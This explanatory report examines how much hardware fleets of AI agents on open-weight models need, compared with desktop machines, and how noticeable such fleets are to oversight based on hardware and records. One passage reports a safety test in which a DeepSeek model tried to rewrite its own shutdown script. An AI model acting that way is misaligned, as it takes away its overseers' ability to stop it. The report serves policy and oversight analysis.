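# Hardware for fleets of AI agents on open-weight models, compared with one person's machine

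## Why the number of agents matters for oversight of AI

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and, with enough hardware, run. An AI agent is one session in which a model works through a task in many steps, calling software tools and reading the results. A person can run one or two agents on a desktop computer. A company, criminal group or government agency with more machines can run hundreds or thousands at once. Many agents under one operator are called a fleet.

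The size of a fleet matters for oversight because many proposals for checking what people do with AI rely on hardware: the chips, the sites that house them, and the firms that sell or rent them out. A fleet becomes noticeable at some size between a single agent, which uses too little hardware for outsiders to notice, and a large data center, whose thousands of chips and large power supply are hard to miss. That size depends on how much hardware each additional agent needs. Each one needs less than one might guess, because many agents can share one copy of a model.

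### Open-weight models

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets during training. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights behind ChatGPT and Claude on servers they control, so they can log or filter users' requests and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so users can run the model without a company handling their requests.

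Open-weight models range from under 1 billion to nearly 3 trillion parameters, according to Gillin's *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (2026), and their licenses also vary widely. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the information about training data that the formal definition of open source requires. That gap hardly matters for oversight, because an operator can run a model without this information.

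Anyone who runs the weights themselves also loses any safeguards that ran on the provider's servers. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test by Concordia AI, a safety organization, in which a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. These figures cover one behavior in one evaluation and may not carry over to others.

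Mozilla estimates that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. Use of open-weight models has also grown quickly. Gillin reports that their share of traffic on Vercel's gateway, which routes developers' requests to many models, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026.

Some developers have become more careful about what they publish. On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek issued a policy requiring separate approval to release the weights of a model already cleared for its online service. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) also reports restrictions on releasing weights. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes a Chinese proposal to require official approval before developers share frontier models abroad, though approval would be automatic for open-source technology.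 These measures concern future models. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so hardware is one of the few things left to check for those models.

### Tokens, GPUs and the size of a model

A language model processes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. It generates one token at a time, and the hardware has to go through the model's weights again for each one. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do this work well because they carry out thousands of calculations in parallel and have their own fast memory. The weights need to stay in or near that memory the whole time the model runs.

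The memory a model's parameters need, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits used for each, divided by eight. A model with 35 billion parameters needs 70 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits per parameter and 17.5 GB at 4 bits. Nvidia's H100, a data-center GPU that policy proposals often use as a unit, has 80 GB of memory.

In an older, "dense" design, the model uses every parameter to compute every token. The large open-weight models of 2025 and 2026 instead use a mixture of experts, as ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape* explains. Developers split much of each layer into separate blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The model card for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B lists 256 experts, of which the router picks eight, plus one that every token uses. The parameters the model uses for a given token are called active parameters.

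In this design, the number of active parameters largely determines how much calculation each token takes, while the total number determines how much memory the model occupies. All the experts have to be in memory because the next token may use any of them. A lone user therefore has to keep a huge model in memory while using only a few percent of it at any moment.

Five models serve as examples from here on. The last column assumes 4 bits per parameter and leaves out the memory each agent needs for its own text.

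| Model | Weights published | Total parameters | Active parameters | Memory for weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | April 2026 | 35 billion | 3 billion | about 18 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | April 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | about 142 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | about 372 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | about 800 GB |
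| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | about 1,400 GB |

The figures come mostly from the developers: Alibaba Cloud for Qwen, DeepSeek (2026) for the two V4 models, and Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, for that model. DeepSeek's documentation gives V4 Flash 285 billion parameters, while Raschka's catalogue of model designs, *LLM Architecture Gallery*, gives 284 billion. For GLM, the figures of 744 billion total and 40 billion active parameters are those the Chinese company Z.ai stated for the earlier GLM-5. According to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*, the published GLM-5.2 files contain 753 billion. These differences would change a hardware estimate by at most a percent or two. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and promised to publish the weights within two weeks. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so the same hardware figures apply to both.

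The largest model needs 80 times as much memory as the smallest and has about 35 times as many active parameters. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to run at 4 bits, but its weights would still fill the memory of about eighteen H100s. The copy of Moonshot's model card on Dell's model hub lists only one compatible Dell machine, a data-center server with Nvidia B300 GPUs.

Newer models have arrived since, mostly within the same range:

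- DeepSeek updated its small model in October as V4.1-Flash-1017. The company advertised shorter outputs, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026), and fewer tokens per task mean less hardware time per task.
- The French company Mistral released the weights of its 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 on October 29, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported.
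- In November came Kimi K3.1 Pro, the same size as K3, and Tencent's Hy4, with 770 billion parameters and 49 billion active, both in Raschka's gallery.

GLM-5.4, which Z.ai launched on November 23, sends each token through 28 of its 78 layers twice, so it does more calculation per token without using more memory for weights. For such models, the active-parameter count understates the computation per token. Z.ai had not released the weights at launch but planned to do so after "necessary safety hardening," according to the announcement quoted in *GLM-5.4* (Willison, 2026).

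### What an agent does with a model

An agent works in a loop. The model reads its context, which is the text of its instructions, the work so far and the latest results. It then writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that requests an action such as running a program, searching the web or editing a file. Ordinary software outside the model carries out the action and adds the result to the context while the model waits. The loop then repeats.

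The context tends to grow with each turn of the loop. Moonshot AI's instructions for Kimi K3 require the surrounding software to return each of the model's earlier messages in full, including its reasoning and tool calls. In a web-browsing test, the company let the context reach 300,000 tokens before compressing it. The loop can also run for many turns. For one programming benchmark, the GLM-5.2 tests allowed up to 2,000 turns and six hours per task, according to SemiAnalysis. On Z.ai's private coding benchmark, GLM-5.3 wrote about 75,000 tokens per task at its highest effort setting, not counting what it read.

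An agent therefore keeps a lot of text in memory but writes only in bursts, and between bursts it waits for a test to finish or a page to load. During the wait, the GPU can serve someone else's agent. The agent's tools run on ordinary processors and can need a lot of processing power and memory. Alibaba Cloud's setup for a benchmark of command-line tasks, for example, specified 32 CPUs and 48 GB of ordinary memory. A fleet needs this hardware too, though GPUs are scarcer.

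Adding agents helps most with work that divides easily, and much less with tasks in which each step depends on the last. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3, working with Chinese security teams, found 2,436 software vulnerabilities in 269 projects. Each project can be searched separately, so an operator with a hundred agents can cover in a day roughly what one agent would cover in three months, whether the operator means to repair the flaws or exploit them.

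### Training a model and running it

In training, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens and, after each batch, adjusts its parameters, or weights, so that it predicts the text a little better. Running the finished model, called inference, does not change them. By a common rule of thumb, inference takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, and training takes about six, because it also involves calculating how to change each parameter.

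The larger difference between training a model and running it is the number of tokens. One model in Raschka's gallery, a German-English model with 3.2 billion active parameters, was trained on 26.68 trillion tokens. Training takes three times as much computing per token, so it took as much as running the model on about 80 trillion tokens. An agent that writes 75,000 tokens per task would have to complete about a billion tasks to use that much. Reading also takes computing, but even if it made each task take ten times as much, the agent would have to complete about a hundred million tasks.

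Developers want that work done in weeks or months, so they need a great many GPUs in constant communication. According to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’* (Franzen, 2026), Mistral trained Large 4 over roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs in its own European data centers. That is close to 6 million GPU-hours. The finished weights, at 4 bits each, take up about 500 GB and would fit in one server with eight H100s.

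Proposals for verifying AI agreements build on the training side of this contrast. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives five reasons for checking computing power. Frontier AI requires it, and the amount used in training has doubled about every six months for a decade. Large clusters are physically detectable. Chips are physical objects that a state can withhold, unlike algorithms. Their capacity is measurable. Supply is concentrated, with TSMC making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The brief describes a reporting system in which developers give notice before training a highly capable model and computing providers confirm that notice before granting access. At first, the system would cover only large training runs, to spare smaller organizations the burden.

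Parts of this argument weaken when someone runs a model that another organization has already trained. The operator did not pay for training, which is the expensive step, and can copy the weights as easily as any other file. Chips good enough for a small model are in shops and homes, far from any concentrated point of supply. But running agents still takes chips, and one can still calculate how many. Whether anyone can detect those chips depends on how many there are, and therefore on the number of agents.

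### Three senses of "noticeable"

People could notice a fleet from physical signs at the site, such as the electricity it draws, the heat it gives off, its cooling equipment and its building. They could find it in records, such as a chip seller's order book or a cloud company's list of customers and what they rent. They could also notice its effects, as fraud victims do, or network defenders who see unusual traffic.

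A fleet of agents can leave physical signs, records and effects on outsiders, but not always all three. An operator who rents GPUs has no site to inspect but does have an account with a provider. An operator who owns them may have no cloud account, only a purchase record and an electricity bill. Effects depend least on the amount of hardware, since a single agent can do conspicuous damage and a thousand agents can work for a month without affecting any outsider. The subject here is physical signs and records, because they grow with the amount of hardware.

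Noticing hardware also does not reveal its purpose. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers tamper-detecting power meters on chips as one tool, but acknowledges that they could not show what the chips were computing. A fleet of agents searching for software flaws may draw about as much power as a customer-service chatbot of the same size. "Noticeable" therefore means that an observer with access to the site or the records could tell that computing equipment on this scale is present, and could then ask what it is for.

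## What one person's machine can run

Manufacturers now sell personal computers for running AI agents. In November 2026, Nvidia presented a line of compact desktops with up to 128 GB of memory. *NVIDIA RTX Spark Compact Desktops Out Now* (Walker, 2026) recommends them for local models and "always-on agents." The processor and GPU share one pool of memory, so these machines can hold models that would not fit on an ordinary graphics card. Their speed and the number of agents they can run depend on more than memory size.

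### Memory bandwidth and the speed of one agent

To write a token, the GPU has to read every active weight from memory. The calculation for a single token is small, as Tom's Hardware's *Exploring Apple Silicon’s local AI performance with the Mac Studio* (2026) explains, so a model can write only about as fast as the memory delivers the weights. That delivery rate, the memory bandwidth, puts a ceiling on the speed of a single agent:

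maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the active weights

Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer built around the company's GB10 chip, has a memory bandwidth of 273 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 3 billion active parameters, which take up 3 GB at 8 bits each. The ceiling on generation speed is therefore 273 ÷ 3, or about 91 tokens per second. At 4 bits, the active parameters take up 1.5 GB, and the ceiling doubles to about 182 tokens per second.

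The limit applies to writing (decode), not reading (prefill). In prefill the model processes many input tokens at once, so it uses each weight many times for each load from memory, and calculation becomes the bottleneck. Apple Must's *Apple confirms up to 4x MLX AI performance boost with macOS 26.2* reports this difference in a comparison by Apple's researchers, where the M5 chip produced the first token up to 4.1 times as fast as the older M4 but wrote the following tokens only 19 to 27% faster.

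The formula also explains why desktop machines have only recently become useful for agents. At 4-bit precision, a machine running a dense model with 70 billion parameters must read about 40 GB per token. That limited a Mac with an M4 Max chip to 8 to 12 tokens per second, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model from August 2025, has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token, so the machine reads less than 3 GB per token.

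Speculative decoding can raise a machine's speed above the ceiling. A small helper model, or an extra part of the main one, predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass. Each correct prediction yields another token from the same reading of the weights. The gain depends on how predictable the text is. In *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B optimizations on single Spark*, a user who tuned the previous Qwen model of the same size on one DGX Spark reported 85 to 101 tokens per second when the model wrote code. In short chats, speculative decoding slowed the model to about 44 tokens per second, compared with 60 to 66 without it.

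Most measured speeds are well below the ceiling. *Qwen3.6 35B A3B*, published by vLLM, a widely used program for running models, reports 97.7 tokens per second on a DGX Spark at 4 bits in August 2026. Even with speculative decoding, that is only a little over half of the 182 tokens per second that the formula allows without it. Two linked DGX Sparks running the model at 8 bits have the same combined ceiling, and one user reports getting 78 tokens per second from them in *Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (and FP8) has landed*.

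A Tom's Hardware comparison suggests why. The M4 Max has twice the bandwidth of the GB10, and it was 1.8 times as fast on a dense 12-billion-parameter model but only 25% faster on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. With so few weights to read, the other work for each token probably takes up much of the time. Larger models come closer to the speed given by the formula. A model with 122 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, has a ceiling of about 55 tokens per second on a DGX Spark at 4 bits. *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on single Spark* reports a rise from 28 to 51 tokens per second after weeks of tuning, which included speculative decoding.

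Long contexts slow an agent further, because the GPU also has to read the KV cache, the stored results of processing the context. The two linked Sparks slowed from 78 to 64 tokens per second at a context of 131,000 tokens. On a 64 GB Mac with Apple's M5 Pro chip, the same Qwen model's speed ranged from 97 down to 45 tokens per second with contexts of 8,000 to 195,000 tokens, according to *Apple M5 Pro 20-core 64GB (oMLX oQ6e + MTP)* (2026) from RigBase, which collects measurements from home users.

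### Real programming tasks on a DGX Spark

Speeds like these are fast enough for a person to read along, but they do not show whether the machine can do an agent's work. *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?*, from the Belgian chip technology research center imec, describes a direct test from July 2026. Imec staff had Claude Code, Anthropic's program for coding agents, work through 64 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long programming problems drawn from real software projects. They tested several open-weight models on several kinds of hardware. On the DGX Spark, they ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at 8 bits with speculative decoding. The agents' tools ran on rented processors elsewhere, so the Spark only had to run the model.

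The Spark could handle one or two sessions at a time. Beyond that, imec's staff reported "an avalanche of time-out errors." Even a single session took almost three times as long per task as Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The Qwen model solved 37.1% of the tasks, or about 24 of the 64, and Opus 4.8 solved 62.5%. The Qwen figure is an average over runs with different numbers of sessions, and it depends more on the model than on the Spark.

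imec judged speed by the patience of a developer waiting for an answer. An operator who leaves an agent running overnight can put up with a threefold delay. Time-outs are harder to accept, but better settings may prevent some of them. imec expects that tuning the software can sometimes double what a machine handles, and other users have had better results. Solmaz (2026), in a short post from June, reported four simultaneous generations at 50 tokens per second each on a single GB10. That was a 4-bit version of the model, and the post does not say how much text each generation had in its context. A well-tuned Spark may therefore sustain about four agents if their contexts stay short. For long programming tasks, imec's one or two is the safer figure.

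The price of such a machine rose through 2026 because memory was scarce. Nvidia raised the DGX Spark from $3,999 to $4,699 in February, according to NVIDIA's *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement* (2026). In October it added a version with half the memory, starting at $4,999, according to Kampman's *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline* (2026). On November 28, Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026) listed 128 GB machines with the same GB10 chip at $5,999 from ASUS, though that one had sold out, and $7,901 from Dell. The cheapest 128 GB machine in the comparison cost $3,499.99 and uses AMD's Strix Halo chip, whose bandwidth of 256 GB/s is slightly lower than the GB10's.

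None of them needs a special power supply. The DGX Spark comes with a 240-watt adapter, about the size of a gaming laptop's.

### Larger models on graphics cards, Macs and linked desktops

Nvidia's RTX 5090, the fastest card for gaming PCs, has about 3.3 times the memory bandwidth of an M4 Max but only 32 GB of memory. ToolBrain's *Mac Studio M4 Max for Local LLMs* puts a complete PC with this card at $5,000 to $8,000 and its power draw at 450 to 600 watts. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B fits in the card's memory at 4 bits, but vLLM limits its context to 64,000 tokens on this card, so an agent on a long job would have to compress its context often. The other four example models do not fit.

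Professional cards offer both speed and ample memory. The RTX Pro 6000 has 96 GB, so two could hold DeepSeek V4 Flash at 4 bits. Together they would draw about 1,200 watts at full load. In Hardware Corner's *Apple M5 Max for Local LLMs* (2026), one card running a 122-billion-parameter model generated 98 tokens per second, compared with 66 on Apple's M5 Max. The difference was much larger in prefill, where the card processed 3,055 tokens per second and the M5 Max processed 881.

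Apple's Mac Studio is the usual choice for people who want to run a large model on a single quiet machine. The version that Tom's Hardware tested in September 2026 for its *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* cost $12,299 and had 256 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 1.2 terabytes per second. It can run DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. RigBase's *Apple M5 Ultra 64-core 256GB (oMLX oQ2e + MTP)* (2026) shows that the machine runs it at 114 tokens per second with a context of 1,000 tokens and 28 tokens per second with a context of 195,000, using at most 194 GB of memory. Geerling's *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* reports that the previous generation, with the M3 Ultra chip, draws less than 250 watts in use and less than 10 when idle.

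Some owners already use such a Mac for agents every day. *M5 Ultra Mac Studio Review* (Viticci, 2026) describes using one to run personal assistants and subagents that take on parts of a larger job. Viticci found that a PC with an RTX 5090 was still faster, but bigger, hotter and louder. Viticci gives curiosity, privacy and cost as reasons for turning to local models, but says the hardware costs as much as several years of Anthropic's most expensive subscription.

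A Mac with 512 GB of memory can hold GLM-5.2, which needs about 372 GB at 4 bits. MacStories' *The Potential of M6 and M5 Ultra for Local AI on macOS* reports running GLM-5.2 at up to 17 tokens per second on a 512 GB M3 Ultra, and Kimi K3 at up to 3 tokens per second on the same machine. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1,400 GB at 4 bits, so running it there must have required compressing them much further or leaving part of them on the drive. A task that requires 75,000 tokens of output would take about seven hours with Kimi K3 at 3 tokens per second, and about an hour and a quarter with GLM-5.2 at 17.

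Another way to reach this size is to link several small desktops. One hobbyist connected four GB10 machines through a fast network switch and described the result in *GLM-5.2 on a 4× GB10 cluster*. Their combined 512 GB of memory was too little for the 4-bit weights, a 256,000-token context and the software that speeds up decoding. The hobbyist therefore removed 15% of the model's experts, cutting each layer from 256 to 218 and the whole model to about 636 billion parameters. This freed about 12 GB on each machine. The cluster then generated 20 to 22 tokens per second for one user, or about 13 without speculative decoding.

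If the four machines read their shares of the weights in parallel, their combined bandwidth of about 1,090 GB/s would allow 55 tokens per second. The network likely causes part of the shortfall, because linked machines have to exchange intermediate results many times for each token. The hobbyist called the project a proof of concept and had tried the pruned model on only a few prompts, too few to show how much of GLM-5.2's ability survived.

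At late-November prices, the four machines would cost $24,000 to $32,000, plus the switch. Their adapters can supply at most 960 watts in total, less than an electric kettle uses, and actual use may be much lower. According to *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B-int4-AutoRound*, another owner of four GB10 machines recorded 134 watts for all of them while running a 397-billion-parameter model, though this was probably the chips' own reading and not a measurement at the wall.

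Apple's researchers ran Meta's Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, on four M5 Ultra Macs at 36.7 tokens per second with a context of about 8,000 tokens, according to KMUG's Korean report *맥 스튜디오 4대로 8,160억 매개변수 AI 모델 구동…초당 36토큰 넘어* (2026). Four Macs like the one Tom's Hardware tested would cost about $49,000. At that price, an individual can run a model with hundreds of billions of parameters at home on an ordinary household circuit.

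### Why more agents overwhelm a desktop

All of these results are for one user or a handful at most. With more agents, the first bottleneck is usually prefill, the processing of input. Suppose an agent runs a test that returns 20,000 tokens of output, which the model has to process before the agent can take its next step. A DGX Spark running Qwen3.6-35B-A3B processes about 6,300 input tokens per second and finishes in a little over three seconds. The four-machine cluster running GLM-5.2 processes about 500 per second and takes 40 seconds. If ten agents on the cluster return such results at about the same time, the last one waits almost seven minutes.

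Macs are even slower at processing the prompt, the stage called prefill. On a 512 GB M3 Ultra running GLM-5 at 4 bits, a 16,000-token prompt took 137 seconds to process before the first word appeared, according to measurements published by oMLX, a program for running models on Macs. Prefill can matter more than writing speed even for one agent. When Tom's Hardware had several machines write 1,024 tokens from a context of about 33,000, the GB10 finished sooner and used less energy than the M4 Max, although the M4 Max wrote faster.

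The machine normally keeps the KV cache so that an agent doesn't have to reread its whole context at every step. In *80 t/s with Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-FP8*, two linked Sparks took 8.5 seconds to process a prompt of about 81,000 tokens the first time and one second when it was repeated. imec found that caches can cover up to 98% of the input tokens in coding work. But every agent needs its own cache, and a machine with just enough memory for a large model has little left over. On the M3 Ultra with GLM-5, memory use rose from 392 to 403 GB as one context grew from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. At that rate, about ten agents with short contexts, or one with a long context, would fill the remaining memory.

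When the caches no longer fit in memory, the software has to discard some of them and process those contexts again later. If 98% of an agent's input was cached, losing the cache means processing fifty times as much input. The machine has to do this extra work when it is already behind, so performance can collapse suddenly instead of declining a little with each new agent.

Low memory bandwidth limits how many agents a machine can serve at once. It can compute tokens for several agents in one pass over the weights, but in a mixture-of-experts model each agent's token may need different experts, so each pass has to read more of the weights. In oMLX's measurements on the M3 Ultra, eight simultaneous requests raised total output only from 17 to 44 tokens per second, or 5.5 each. The owner of the four GB10 machines running the 397-billion-parameter model found that two simultaneous users worked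 best. With four, total output still rose, but each user waited 20 seconds for the first token after a 16,000-token prompt.

Data-center GPUs are much stronger on all these counts. Nvidia's H200 has nearly 18 times the bandwidth of a DGX Spark, and imec got at least 30 times as many tokens per second from an H200 as from a Spark with the same Qwen model. Running a hundred agents on long programming tasks would take 50 to 100 DGX Sparks.

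The table lists what each machine costs and can do. Only the DGX Spark's agent count comes from a test with full agent tasks. The other agent counts are estimates for agents with long contexts, based on the speeds and memory limits above. The Mac power figures assume that the M5 Ultra draws about as much power as the M3 Ultra.

| Machine | Price | Power in use | Largest practical model | Agents at once |
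|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming PC with one RTX 5090 | $5,000–8,000 | 450–600 W | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at 4 bits, context up to 64,000 tokens | 1–2 |
| DGX Spark or similar GB10 machine, 128 GB | $5,999–7,901 | up to 240 W | 122 billion parameters at 4 bits | 1–2, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
| Mac Studio with M5 Ultra, 256 GB | $12,299 | about 250 W | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1–2 |
| Four linked GB10 machines | $24,000–32,000, plus a switch | up to 960 W | GLM-5.2 at 4 bits, with 15% of its experts removed | 1–2 |
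| Four linked M5 Ultra Macs | about $49,000 | about 1,000 W | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion parameters | 1–2 |

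## How one copy of a model serves many agents

A desktop computer has trouble with a third or fourth agent, but a data-center server can serve dozens or hundreds with a single copy of the model. Part of the difference comes from faster chips. The rest is because agents need the GPUs only some of the time, and the model has already processed most of the text they send it.

### The shape of agent traffic

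The best records of agent traffic come from programming. In *Serving GLM-5.2 for Agentic Workloads on llm-d*, Ayoub, Fama and colleagues at Red Hat and IBM analyzed 219 recorded Claude Code sessions containing 78,099 requests to the model. They work on llm-d, open-source software for running a model across many servers. In the median request from a main agent, the model received 195,000 tokens and returned 317. The two counts come from different tokenizers, so their ratio is approximate.

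Nearly all of that input is repeated, because each request contains the whole session so far. The median request was 632 tokens longer than the one before it. In 96% of turns, at least 90% of the input matched an earlier turn word for word. If the KV cache were lost, the median request would therefore require processing about 300 times as many tokens.

Other collections show the same pattern. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 sessions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex from 43 developers. The median request had 119,000 tokens of cached input, 875 tokens of new input and 214 tokens of output. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology* documents a newer set of 393 sessions, with medians of 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. All three sets come from people who use coding agents at work. Agents that send messages or search the web may have much shorter contexts,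 which would make them cheaper to run.

Between requests to the model, an agent waits for its tools. The median pause in the 219 sessions was two seconds, but one pause in ten lasted at least 24 seconds and one in a hundred more than 11 minutes. Zhu and colleagues found that tool calls longer than a minute made up 4% of calls but 85% of the time spent on tools. While an agent was working on a user's request, tools took about 60% of the time and the model about 41%, with a little overlap.

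The GPUs can therefore support more agents than they serve at any one moment. Of 100 agents working without a break, about 40 would be using the model at a given moment and 60 would be waiting for tools. People add far longer pauses. When Zhu and colleagues included the time users spent reading and typing, capping each pause at an hour, the model was busy for only 14.5% of a session. An unattended fleet has no such pauses, so 40% is the better estimate for it.

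Subagents complicate this count because each has its own context and several may call the model at once. One agent may have no active requests at one moment and a dozen at the next. More than half of the requests in the 219 sessions came from groups of subagents. The median group made seven requests, and the largest tenth each made 51 or more. Benchmarks also define concurrency differently. SemiAnalysis counts open agent sessions, whereas Ayoub and colleagues count simulated clients that each keep one request active in their load tests.

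### Reading the weights once for many agents

When a GPU reads the weights to write one agent's next token, it can use the same reading for every other agent that needs a token at that moment. This is batching, and the number of requests that share a reading is the batch size. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time for one step of a dense model as the larger of two quantities:

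reading time = size of the weights ÷ memory bandwidth

calculation time = 2 × number of parameters × batch size ÷ operations per second

The reading time does not depend on the batch size. As long as reading takes longer than calculating, another agent adds almost nothing to the time for a step. The two times are equal when

batch size = bytes per parameter × operations per second ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

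Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked GPUs, can perform 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and read 576 terabytes per second from memory. At half a byte per parameter, reading the model's weights takes as long as computing with them at a batch of about 310. Adding agents beyond that slows all the others without raising total output.

This simple version leaves out the KV caches. Each agent has its own context, so the GPUs have to read each cache separately. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) includes these reads in its calculation for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on the same rack. Each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Over those 1,000 steps, reading the weights takes 868 milliseconds in total, and reading each request's cache adds half a millisecond. A batch of 100 requests takes 918 milliseconds, and a batch of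 800 takes 1,268, which is eight times the output in 38% more time. At about 870 requests, the GPUs' arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and larger batches bring no further gains.

Prefill gains almost nothing from batching, because a single long prompt already keeps the GPU's processors busy. Agents can share decode work, but the work of processing new input grows in proportion to the number of agents.

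Caching affects how many agents can share the hardware. When Epoch AI raised the input to 25,000 tokens, the largest useful batch fell from about 870 to 130. Its model assumes the GPUs process every prompt from scratch. An agent that reuses more than 90% of its input avoids most of that processing, so a larger batch remains useful. But the GPUs still have to read the long caches at every step.

Actual systems are slower than these formulas suggest. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same design. In the best fit, the hardware reached 65% of its rated calculation speed and 30% of its rated memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. The low bandwidth figure also reflects the time GPUs spend exchanging data, which Epoch AI's model does not count separately.

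### Why mixture-of-experts models need large batches

In a mixture-of-experts model, agents share less of the reading, because their tokens usually go to different experts. Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, give the average number of distinct experts that a batch uses in each layer:

experts used = N × (1 − (1 − k/N)^b)

N is the number of experts in the layer, k the number that each token uses, and b the batch size. The formula assumes that the router spreads tokens evenly. In the tested Qwen3 models, each token uses 8 of 128 experts, so a batch of 16 uses about 82 distinct experts, ten times as many as a single token. On an H100, the measured time for these layers rose with the number of distinct experts.

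GLM-5.2 has 256 such experts in each of its mixture-of-experts layers and uses eight per token, according to SemiAnalysis. The formula gives these figures for it:

| Batch size | Distinct experts read per layer | Expert readings per token written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 31 | 7.6 |
| 16 | 102 | 6.4 |
| 64 | 222 | 3.5 |
| 256 | 256 | 1.0 |
| 1,024 | 256 | 0.25 |

With 16 agents, the GPUs read only a fifth less expert data per token than with one. In a dense model, the reduction would be fifteen sixteenths. The large reductions come only once the batch uses nearly every expert, because further agents then add almost no reading. *XShare* (2026) reports a similar rise in the share of experts in use, from 62% at a batch of 32 to 95% at 64. The small reduction at low batch sizes helps explain why desktop machines gain so little from serving a few agents at once.

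The gains from larger batches also continue for longer in a mixture-of-experts model, because each expert receives only a small share of the tokens. Calculation therefore becomes the bottleneck at a much larger batch size than in a dense model. Oncescu and colleagues estimate that size at about 1,600 for Qwen3. A fleet of several hundred agents thus benefits far more from sharing a large mixture-of-experts model than a fleet of ten, which gains little.

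Operators can raise the number of tokens per expert through expert parallelism, which spreads the experts over many GPUs. Each GPU holds a few experts, and each token goes to the GPUs that hold the experts it needs. According to *LatentMoE* (2026), the average number of tokens per expert is the total number of tokens across all the GPUs, times k, divided by N. Suppose eight servers each hold a full copy of GLM-5.2 and each serve 128 requests. Each expert then processes four tokens per reading on average. If the servers instead share one set of experts and pool their 1,024 requests, the average rises to 32.

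Pooling also frees the memory that the seven extra sets of experts took up. But tokens have to travel to their experts and back in every expert layer, so the servers need very fast links. Data centers use specialized networks for this, and ordinary office networking would be too slow to keep the GPUs busy.

### How many agents fit in memory

Each open agent also needs room for its KV cache. This sets a limit on the number of agents that is separate from speed:

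maximum agents = (total memory − weights − overhead) ÷ (context length × KV bytes per token)

GLM-5.2 stores 576 bytes per token in each of its 78 layers, or about 45 kilobytes in total. A context of 100,000 tokens takes up 4.5 GB. NVIDIA lists 2.1 terabytes of total GPU memory for its DGX B300, a server with eight B300 GPUs. Supermicro's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture Solutions* (2025) lists 288 GB per GPU, which would total 2.3 terabytes, so the lower figure is safer to use.

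GLM-5.2's weights take up about 750 GB at 8 bits per parameter. Setting aside another 210 GB, a tenth of the memory, for working space leaves 1,140 GB, enough for about 250 agents. With 4-bit weights, about 335 would fit. If each context were 195,000 tokens long, like the median request in the 219 sessions, 130 agents would fit with the 8-bit weights.

Measurements show that such an estimate can be far too high. Eight H200 GPUs have 1,128 GB of memory, which by the same calculation leaves room for 5.9 million tokens of context, or 59 agents. But when Ayoub and colleagues spread GLM-5.2's experts over eight H200s, they had room for only 1.77 million tokens, or about 18 agents.

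Much of the gap comes from duplicated data, because each GPU kept its own copy of the parts of the model outside the experts. Even when Ayoub and colleagues spread the experts over 16 GPUs, each GPU held about 70 GB of weights, compared with about 47 GB if the weights had been split evenly. Buffers for communication between GPUs take up more memory. On the H200s, the weights alone fill two thirds of the memory, so the duplicates and buffers use up most of the rest. The B300 server has more free memory and would still hold about 210 agents if it lost the same 185 GB.

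Other tests suggest that hundreds of long contexts can fit on such a server. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that eight B300s running DeepSeek V4 Pro kept about 43 million tokens of context in GPU memory while serving 384 agent sessions. That model has its own cache design, so the figure does not apply directly to GLM-5.2.

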